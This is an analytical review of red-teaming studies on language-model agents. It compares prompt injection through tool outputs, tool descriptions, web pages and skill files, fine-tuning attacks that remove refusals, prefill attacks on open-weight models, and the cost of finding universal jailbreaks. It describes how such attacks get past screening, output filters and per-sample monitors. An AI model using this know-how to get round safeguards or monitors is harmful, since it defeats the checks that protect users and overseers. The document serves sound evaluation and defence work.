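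For most of the models, a test of outputs alone would have given roughly the right level of risk, but it would have badly underestimated the risk for the two that looked safest. A company that accepted only models with an attack success rate of 10% or less through outputs would have accepted only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, and both exceeded 10% through descriptions. Two models are too few to support a general rule. Developers may have trained these two against hostile outputs, which researchers have studied for longer, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

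*False Floors* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, let through only about one attack in 478 from AgentDojo's most widely tested family of attacks. A benchmark on which an old model scores so well can hardly distinguish between newer ones. GPT-5.4's results also show that a model can have a perfect score in one location and a serious weakness in the other.

### Predicting the weaker location

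Testing both locations doubles the number of attacks, so Sakib and colleagues checked whether a tester could use earlier results to choose one. For each model, they took three suites, found the location with the higher average success rate, and used that location to attack the model in the fourth suite. They repeated this for every suite, and 40 of the 52 predictions (76.9%) were correct.

Always testing tool outputs would have done nearly as well as predicting the weaker location. In the published results, tool outputs were the weaker location or tied in 34 of the 52 cases (65%). Attacks at the predicted location succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% through tool outputs alone and 46.5% when the tester already knew the weaker location. The researchers put the gain over tool outputs alone at 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 18.2. Since the interval includes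 zero, the results from 13 models are not enough to show that the method would help with others.

Results from other developers' models did not help the researchers choose a location. When they chose without any results from the target model's developer, the success rate was 30.5%, lower than for outputs alone. Trying five task pairs in both locations first worked better, and attacks at the location that looked weaker then succeeded 44.1% of the time on the remaining tasks. Someone looking for a way into a new model can therefore start with five paired trials, but someone who has to report how safe the model is still needs full results from both locations.

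### When the attacker rewrites the text

Using identical text isolates the effect of location, but a real attacker can write different text for each location. In an experiment in *MCPTox*, text written for tool outputs succeeded much less often when moved into tool descriptions. An identical-text test can therefore underestimate the risk at the location that suits the text less.

Sakib and colleagues relied on a single attack template, which was clearly not the strongest available. On some of the models that were weak to descriptions, the full template succeeded 42.2% of the time, while four versions that each left out one component succeeded between 46.7% and 58.3% of the time. A stronger template might have changed which location looked weaker.

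A second study, *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), suggests that it would. Syed and Yasaei tested ten open-weight models, and in nine of them attacks succeeded more often through tool descriptions than through tool outputs. Among models that their developers promote for tool use, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time through descriptions and 6.7% through outputs. For general-purpose models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. They conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

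The researchers ran 50 cases through tool descriptions and a different 24 through tool outputs, so this comparison did not use the same attacks, despite the paper's title. Three models appear in both studies, and for all three the weaker location differs between the two.

| Model | Outputs, Sakib and colleagues | Descriptions, Sakib and colleagues | Outputs, Syed and Yasaei | Descriptions, Syed and Yasaei |
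|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 1.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 8.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |

Even within Sakib and colleagues' own work, the location where Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable changed. In a small repeat outside AgentDojo, with four simple scenarios, attacks on it succeeded 25% of the time through tool outputs and 75% through tool descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 kept their original patterns. A model's weaker location therefore depends on the attack text and the tasks as well as the model.

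A thorough evaluation needs two kinds of test. The first places identical text in both locations to measure the effect of location. The second uses the best attack the testers can write for each location, which gives a better estimate of the risk. If the budget allows only one, the second is preferable because it is closer to what a capable attacker would do.

### Comparing tool text with the user's own words

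In another, more carefully controlled comparison, Syed and Yasaei put the same hostile instruction either in the user's message or in the text of a tool. The result depended on whether the agent had tools available in both cases. When the instruction was in the user's message, giving the agent tools raised the attack's success rate from 24.3% to 52.5% for models promoted for tool use and from 54.0% to 77.7% for general-purpose models.

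An uncontrolled comparison can mislead testers about which channel is more vulnerable, as results for Qwen3 Next 80B show. Hostile tool text succeeded against the model 41.5% of the time. The same instructions in a user's message succeeded 16.0% of the time when the model had no tools and 83.7% when it had them. A tester who compared the agent with a plain chatbot would conclude that tool text was more vulnerable by 25.5 points, but when the model had tools in both cases, the user's message was more vulnerable by 42.2 points. Part of the difference between the two user-message rates may come from scoring, since a judge model read the chatbot's answers while a program checked the agent's tool calls.

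Attack success rates also depend on the tools used in the test. Syed and Yasaei ran their ten models on 379 cases from *MCPTox*, which has a larger and more realistic set of tools. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded between 1.8% and 20.8% of the time, compared with 16% to 73% on their own cases. The order of the models was similar but far from identical, with a rank correlation of 0.62. To estimate how often attacks would succeed against a particular product, an evaluator should therefore test it with the tools it will have in use.

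Testers also need to agree on when an attack has succeeded. In the web-agent benchmark WASP, 58.3% of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the model take a step towards the attacker's goal, but across the models tested, only 0% to 17% of attacks reached the goal. For this reason, *PACE* reports each benchmark's own measure separately.

### Defences that protect one location

Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models, using only the banking suite. The first repeats the user's request, the second marks untrusted text, and the third is a filter that examines the tool descriptions and withholds some tools from the model.

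The average column weights both locations equally. The last column shows the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 34.6% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 32.5% | 72.9% |
| Marking untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
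| Filtering tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request lowered the average of the two rates from 34.6% to 32.5%, but raised the higher rate, which is the worst-channel rate here, from 51.1% to 54.6%. A developer who published only the average would report a small improvement, even though an attacker who can write a tool description has at least as good a chance as before. The average doesn't show this because it includes a location that such an attacker doesn't have to use.

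The rise in successful attacks through descriptions may well be noise. The published percentages fit 72 successes in 141 attempts before the defence and 77 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall through outputs is also uncertain. The percentages fit a drop from 26 successes to 15 in 144 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. The researchers published no confidence intervals for this table, but they ran the same task pairs with and without each defence, so the individual results would allow a more sensitive test.

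Sakib and colleagues write that both prompt defences substantially reduced attacks through outputs. Their figures support this only for one defence, repeating the request. The other, marking untrusted text, lowered the rate from 18.1% to 17.4%, a difference of about one attack in 144.

No attacker chose a channel in this experiment, so the table shows what attackers could gain by switching from tool outputs to tool descriptions, but not whether any would.

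The value of repeating the request depends on who can write the tool descriptions. If an agent uses only tools that its developer wrote and checked, outside attackers are mostly limited to tool outputs, and the defence may cut their success rate by more than a third while the agent completes slightly more of its work. If users can install tools from strangers, more than half of the attacks through descriptions still succeed despite the defence.

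The filter blocked attacks in both locations, but task completion fell from 64.6% to 27.1%, which fits a drop from 31 to 13 of 48 tasks. Some of the protection may come from the agent being unable to do much, since an agent without a payment tool can't pay an attacker or anyone else. Evaluators should therefore always report completed tasks alongside blocked attacks.

The three models were also not typical, because before any defence they were far more vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions than through tool outputs. Across all 13 models in the banking suite, attack success averaged 38.7% through outputs and 36.4% through descriptions. On models that are more vulnerable through outputs, such as GPT-4.1, a defence that works only on outputs could lower the worst-channel rate considerably.

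*False Floors* found another way a defence can look harmful. In a pooled comparison on AgentDojo, one defence seemed to raise the rate of successful attacks to 41.7%. But the tests with defences used a single family of attacks, while the tests without them used fifteen. When the researchers compared results for the same family, every defence lowered the rate. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence cut it from 47.7% to 6.8%. Testers who see a rise after a fix should therefore first check whether the mix of attacks changed.

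### Web pages and skill files

Many agents have a browser and can also load skill files. *False Floors* argues that a safeguard against handwritten attacks in web pages would protect two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, where those attacks already fail, and would leave skill files open to attack. Its browser result, in which 0 of 140 attacks succeeded, comes from *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026). Saban also tested both models with hostile skill files.

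In a smaller browser test, Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt encouraged it to follow instructions on the page, which suggests the protection came from training. Attacks through skill files were far more effective. The best handwritten method succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The average success rates across all methods tried were 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4.

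Saban concludes that developers hardened the browser and that the protection did not spread to skill files. The evidence for hardening is strong, because Anthropic's own browser test recorded a fall from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. But Saban did not run the skill-file attacks on Sonnet 4.5, so nobody can tell whether resistance to them changed between the two versions. To find out whether training against one channel also helps with another, a developer has to test both channels on both versions.

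The two tests differed in more than the surface, as *False Floors* acknowledges, although Saban says that only the surface changed. A program looked for telltale actions in the browser, while a judge model scored the coding sessions. Users also load skill files so that the agent will follow them, which gives the model a better reason to obey a skill file than a web page. This makes the high success rate less surprising but does not reduce the danger.

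None of the 140 attempted browser attacks succeeded, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 2.6%, and the result applies only to attacks of the kind Saban wrote. An automated search also failed in all 100 runs, but it had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack, and Saban warns that a better-trained attacker might succeed. In a separate test where the models read pages as images, hostile text in the page content led them to attempt a harmful action in 5 of 20 cases. A safeguard for web pages could therefore still be useful, even if skill files are the more urgent problem.

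*False Floors* also examines four defences for skill files: asking the user to confirm actions, denying network access, auditing code, and reviewing the plan a second time. No attack succeeded in 130 runs with each defence. However, 30 of those runs had no undefended result to compare with, and in another 30 the attack had never worked without a defence either. Only 10 runs closely matched an undefended test that could show a benefit, and zero successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 30.8%.

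The released material contained no software that enforced the four policies, so the agents may have noticed the attacks and declined on their own. That protection would be fragile, because when the researchers chose the existing attack text best suited to GPT-5.4, the share of attacks in which the model pointed out the hostile content fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. An evaluator should first confirm that an attack works on the undefended agent, then rerun it with the defence on and the same model, tasks and settings, and check whether the defence blocked the action or the model declined on its own.

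## Testing fine-tuning, prefilled answers and downloadable weights

An attacker who sends a prompt or plants text in a tool can change only what the model reads, but some attackers have deeper access. A *fine-tuning service* lets a customer train a copy of a model on their own examples, which changes how the copy answers every later request. *Prefilling* lets a user write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both without a company monitoring them.

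The table shows which safeguards each kind of access leaves in force.

| Access | Refusal training | Host's filters | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Intact | In force | In force |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer can weaken it | In force if the host applies them to tuned models | In force |
| Prefilling on a hosted model | Intact, but the attacker skips the point where it works best | In force | In force |
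| Downloaded weights | The attacker can remove it | None | None |

### How providers screen fine-tuning

A provider that sells fine-tuning can check the customer's examples before training and the tuned model's conversations afterwards. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes both checks. OpenAI rejected a data set if too many of its examples broke the company's usage policies. A provider can also have a second model read each conversation and flag those that look harmful.

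*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened fine-tuning data, while Google's Vertex AI did not.

Screening has to tolerate some flagged examples, because the tools make mistakes. In *No, of Course I Can!* (ICLR 2026), Kazdan, Puri and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku with training data that looked harmless. In an earlier version, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran that data through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 10.2% of the attack examples, 9.8% of an ordinary harmless set and 90% of an openly harmful one. A provider could easily set a limit on the share of flagged examples that rejects the openly harmful set, but almost any limit that accepts the harmless set would also accept the attack set.

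### What fine-tuning attacks achieved

On 300 harmful requests, Kazdan and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 8.6% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o judged the answers, including those from its own fine-tuned copy. The researchers also checked several hundred answers by hand and found similar rates. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

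Their other attempts on GPT-4o failed. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful data, and two older attacks with harmless-looking data scored 1.3% and 6%, below the untouched model. The same two attacks reached 73% and 56% on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly, though the Llama runs also used five times as many training examples. Either way, a tester can't estimate the risk of a hosted service by attacking an open model.

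FAR.AI combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks. Its interim report, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The full paper added newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its strongest method brought nearly every model close to the maximum harmfulness score.

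These are weighted scores, not success rates. The StrongREJECT benchmark gives refusals zero and grades other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The grading can be wrong. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that the attack had stopped it from reasoning and made the answers much worse. They reported a lower-scoring attack that left the model more useful.

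A model's usefulness after an attack matters because many prompt jailbreaks reduce it. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues gave four fine-tuned OpenAI models a general knowledge test, and three did about as well as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. Testers should run a test like this alongside the harmful requests, because a model that complies but can no longer do chemistry is less dangerous than the attack's success rate implies.

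Because Google did not screen fine-tuning data on Vertex AI, the researchers could estimate how much protection screening provides. They compared entirely harmful data with the diluted data they had to use on services that screened, where they hid a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The undiluted data raised the harmfulness score by about 50 points more than the diluted data for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only by 10 to 20 points more for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the diluted data had already brought close to the maximum. A screen that forced attackers to dilute their data would have protected the older model much better than the newer one.

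Developers can also filter the tuned model's answers. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, but such a filter would probably not reliably stop attacks designed to get past it. When Kazdan and colleagues put Llama Guard 3, a small open filter, in front of several tuned open models, their attack still succeeded 31% to 47% of the time, compared with 35% to 66% without a defence.

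Prompt tests can help testers choose which fine-tuning attacks to run. In the FAR.AI experiments, jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better when combined with fine-tuning. This pattern rests on few data points, but trying a prompt takes much less compute than a training run. The pattern also raises the possibility that a fix for one channel would help with the other.

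### The limit of checking one sample at a time

Most screening examines one training example or one conversation at a time. Davies and colleagues showed that no check of this kind can be sufficient. Every training example can be an exchange that the provider allows, and every answer from the fine-tuned model can be one that the original model might plausibly have given. The harmful information lies in a pattern across the examples, so even an accurate monitor cannot detect it by examining them one at a time. Similarly, a filter that reads only the latest message of a conversation can miss harmful information spread across several messages.

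To test the argument, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, then asked it multiple-choice questions about making bombs. They compared two new attacks with two older ones that disguise the text in ways a reader would find odd. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly without being blocked, both with no added monitoring and with two monitors, one for policy violations and one for suspicious behaviour.

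| Attack | No monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New attack A | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| New attack B | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Older attack A | 62.3% | 16.4% |
| Older attack B | 90.2% | 34.4% |

The monitors had a large effect on the older attacks but little on the new ones. Davies and colleagues attribute the blocks on new attack B to the monitor misinterpreting its instructions, so a better monitor might block even fewer attempts.

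The 98.4% figure overstates the practical danger. Each question had four options, so an answer conveyed at most two bits, far less than a paragraph of instructions. Guessing would also get a quarter of the questions right. The researchers describe a way to extend the attack to free-form answers, but they tested only multiple choice and say the attack isn't the most practical one available.

The limit also applies only to monitors that examine samples separately. A monitor that compared many samples from the same customer might notice the pattern. Davies and colleagues showed that an attacker could vary the pattern to make it harder to spot, but they didn't test such a monitor against the attack. An evaluator should therefore ask a provider whether its checks cover single samples, whole data sets or everything an account does, because a detection rate on single samples doesn't measure how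 well the provider catches this kind of attack.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

A company can also close the channel by ending the service, as OpenAI is doing in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

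OpenAI now offers fewer models for fine-tuning as well. In a developers' discussion, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer complained that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini were available for training. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest variant, GPT-4.1 nano, to shut down on 23 October. That would leave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, neither of which is close to the company's best current models.

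It is less clear which models Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune in late 2026. The 2025 experiments show only that customers could then train Gemini models on Vertex AI and Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. An evaluator should look up which models each service currently lets customers train and test those models, including any that only approved customers can train.

Ending new fine-tuning doesn't disable models that customers have already tuned. OpenAI will keep running those until it retires the underlying model, so an attacker who removed a model's refusals in 2025 may still be using it. Filters and account monitoring remain necessary until the underlying model is retired.

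None of these experiments followed real attackers, so they can't show where attackers will go when a service closes. OpenAI could look for displacement after 6 January by checking whether jailbreak prompts increase more among customers it had flagged for suspicious training data than among similar customers who never used fine-tuning.

### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling works because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Refusal training mostly affects the opening words, so if an attacker supplies an opening that doesn't refuse, the model often continues from it and answers the request.

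Kazdan and colleagues measured how much depends on the opening in Llama 3 8B, before any fine-tuning. The model began with a refusal on 90.7% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced it to begin with a refusal, it went on to give harmful help 3.7% of the time. When they forced it to begin without one, it did so 87% of the time. Together these figures predict an overall rate of

(0.907 × 3.7%) + (0.093 × 87%) ≈ 11.4%,

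which is not far from the 8.7% they measured directly. An attacker who controls the opening removes the first term and raises the weight on the second from 0.093 to 1, so the rate becomes 87%.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, mainly on 179 requests about weapons capable of mass harm. They tried 23 techniques with five variants each, or 115 attempts per request, and counted a success only if two judge models agreed. Using all the techniques, they obtained harmful help on nearly every request from almost all the large recent models. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still provided harmful help on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

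The comparison is unusually fair because the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the difference. They do explain part of the result for DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful help on 83% of requests when the researchers repeated them without prefilling. A tester who had compared 115 prefilled attempts with a single plain request would have attributed the whole result to prefilling.

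In November 2026, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the start of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. They began every answer with the same short text, so an attacker who obtained it would not have to adapt it to each request.

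An evaluation that sent only direct requests would have given Kimi K3.1 Pro an almost perfect score. But the two figures don't show that prefilling is the model's weakest channel, because a direct request isn't an attack. To find out, a tester would have to compare prefilling with the best jailbreak prompt the same effort could produce.

A host can block prefilled answers by rejecting any request that includes the start of the model's answer, but this protects only the copy it hosts. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November, and anyone who runs the weights controls all the text the model sees, including the start of its answer. The only remaining fix is for the developer to train the model, before release, to recover from a bad opening.

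### Why hosted filters do not travel with the weights

Filters run on the host's computers, so downloaded weights don't include them, and whoever runs the model decides whether to add any. A developer could publish its filter alongside the model, which would help honest businesses, but an attacker would leave it off. The developer also can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded.

A model that refuses direct requests may still have little protection against other attacks. In a FAR.AI test in May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026, *Security Stress Test*) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks succeeded almost every time.

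| Attack | Success rate | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak, reused unchanged | 100% | User prompt | 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | User prompt and system prompt | 45 minutes |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | User prompt, system prompt and start of the answer | 150 minutes |

Deeper access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the attacker no advantage. The attack that needed the least access was also the quickest, and someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Hardening DeepSeek-V4-Pro only against prefilling would leave the worst-channel rate at 100%. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

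The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so their results don't measure what an attacker gains by downloading the weights. The results show that the refusal training failed and that any filters on the service didn't stop the attacks either. To measure the effect of losing the hosted filters, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the hosted model and on a downloaded copy of it.

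*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) set up something close to this for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One configuration used Moonshot's service with both its filter and the model's reasoning mode on. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. In Cisco's test, switching reasoning on halved the success of conversation attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, so a difference between the two Kimi K3 configurations could come partly or wholly from reasoning mode rather than the filter.

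Some protection does remain in downloadable weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. A prefilled opening can stop a model from refusing, but it can't supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. Further training might restore some of the lost ability, so testers should measure what the model can do both at release and after a serious attempt to retrain it.

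The weights of the older Kimi K3 are already public, which limits what this measure can achieve. A joint US and UK government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop working cyber exploits. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, well behind the most capable US models, which reached step 28.5. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro less helpful for hacking can go back to K3, so the relevant comparison for Moonshot is between the two models with their refusals removed.

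Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recommend a version of this for every model that outsiders can train. They would assess the model's abilities before safety training and assume that an attacker can undo that training. This is the right default for open weights, because researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals survive retraining, but as of 2025 Murphy, Bowen and colleagues knew of none that had proved robust. A refusal rate is still worth reporting for people who use the model through a filtered service.

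### Skill, money and identity checks

The reported costs are only a partial answer to the objection that few attackers will use these channels, because they require more skill, money or proof of identity than a prompt does.

Fine-tuning attacks are cheap. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues paid about $50 per training job on the closed models, and each job took 1.5 to 4 hours. Kazdan and colleagues spent about $85. By contrast, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for under an estimated $14,000 on the two strongest models in its July 2026 comparison, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

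The $50 is the cost of running a known fine-tuning attack once, while the $14,000 is an estimate of the cost of finding a prompting attack, so the two figures don't show that fine-tuning is hundreds of times cheaper. The models also differ, since the fine-tuning attacks worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, while the leaderboard tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare the channels fairly, a tester would need to estimate the cost of finding a working attack through each one on the same model.

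Skill matters most for whoever attacks first. FAR.AI's specialists spent 150 minutes on prefilling DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a beginner might need much longer or fail. But once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it, as the 15-minute jailbreak shows. Attackers can also skip the attack by using open-weight models that other people have already stripped of refusals and shared. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the West Point terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, calls this the "abliteration" problem. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine used such a model to write most of their prefilled openings, so they didn't have to remove any refusals themselves.

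Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at four bits each, far more than the memory of a home computer. An attacker can avoid this by renting servers or using a company that hosts the model without filters, as Agarwal did with K3. The host could then monitor the account, so the attacker has less privacy than on their own machines.

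Identity checks could be the strongest barrier, but the published costs don't include getting past one. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so a criminal would have to buy or take over an account that has already been used for fine-tuning. Nobody needs an account to run downloaded weights on their own machine. The sceptic is therefore largely right about fine-tuning at OpenAI, partly right about private copies of the largest open models, and wrong about smaller open models and about hosted services that accept prefilled answers from any customer.

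## Putting a price on an attack and comparing developers

Suppose a jailbreak prompt works 5% of the time and costs 2 cents to send, while a fine-tuning attack works half the time and costs $40 per training run. An attacker can retry, and if the tries are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by its chance of working. That is $0.02 ÷ 0.05 = $0.40 for the prompt and $40 ÷ 0.5 = $80 for fine-tuning, so the prompt is 200 times cheaper. Comparing only attack success rates would make the fine-tuning service look like the weaker channel, because success rates leave out the cost of each try.

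By the same division, a small difference between two rates can mean many more tries for an attacker. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average against Gemini and 71 against GPT. But some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them, so measuring a price directly is better than calculating it from a rate.

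### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measured such prices for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues combined their 67 techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions with no stated purpose and half openly harmful. Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

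1. They tried each attack on 8 requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The screening loses little. An attack that really works on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

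| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. But the two sets of attacks tended to be strongest against the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini. An evaluator can therefore use cheap random search to find the weak domains, but its hit rate is not an estimate of what a skilled attacker would achieve.

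No model had a universal jailbreak in biology. The hosts' filters are a likely reason. When the researchers sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, the four services blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model answered. In explosives, the services hosting Grok and Gemini blocked none, and both models had universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's service also blocked few explosives requests, but the model had no universal jailbreak there, so filtering requests isn't the only way to prevent one.

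The biology result is also less certain than the others because the automated judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in the biology sample. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The judge probably misses fewer answers from strong jailbreaks, since many explosives attacks passed the test even though the judge missed 27% of the real jailbreaks in that domain.

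### Deriving the price

The prices in the table for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the expected cost of finding just one, which is closer to the problem an attacker faces.

They imagine an attacker who picks attacks from the pool at random. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests in total, to confirm that it is universal. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the number of tries needed to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the lower rate and an 80% chance of correctly accepting the higher:

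n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 103.

If a share *s* of attacks pass the quick check, the attacker makes 8 + 95*s* tries per attack on average. If the pool holds *N* attacks, of which about *W* would pass both checks, the attacker works through about *N* ÷ *W* of them before finding one. With an average cost *c* per try, the price is

price = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*.

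The last factor, *R*, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the working attacks are all different and rises when they are variations on one idea.

In an invented example, a try costs 2 cents, 10% of 1,000 attacks pass the quick check, 20 of them are universal, and *R* is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 tries per attack and works through 50 attacks, so the price is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $26.

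The correction for duplicates is debatable, because someone who picks at random from a fixed pool finds one of 20 near-copies as quickly as one of 20 different attacks. *R* is more useful to the developer, because a single fix might stop all the near-copies but not 20 different attacks.

### Where the lower bound comes from

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues then replace *W* with 3, based on the statistical rule of three. If a share *p* of all possible attacks works, the chance that *N* random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. This chance drops to 5% when *pN* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After 1,000 failures, the testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks work, so an attacker would need to try at least 334 on average. The researchers put the corresponding cost at $14,200.

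This bound depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If they had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, it would have been about ten times as high for the same model. It also can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because the same $14,200 appears for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The appendix doesn't explain why the figure is always the same, even though the formula includes the cost per try, which differs between models.

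Timm and colleagues write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that attackers would have to spend at least this much on average. If the share of working attacks were exactly at the limit, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,420.

### Why cyber alone looks cheaper than everything together

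FAR.AI's average price for Grok 4.5 is $58 across all five domains but $24 for cyber. That seems impossible at first, because an attacker who would accept a jailbreak in any domain could search in cyber alone and so should pay no more than $24 on average.

The overall figure includes the spending in all five domains but counts each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several. Suppose testers spend $100 in each domain and find ten jailbreaks, each of which works in all five. The price in every domain is $100 ÷ 10 = $10, while the overall price is $500 ÷ 10 = $50. Calculated this way, the overall price cannot be lower than the price in the cheapest domain. FAR.AI spent $58 per distinct jailbreak across all five domains, but the $24 figure is more relevant to an attacker who would settle for any domain.

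The results don't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, and most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.
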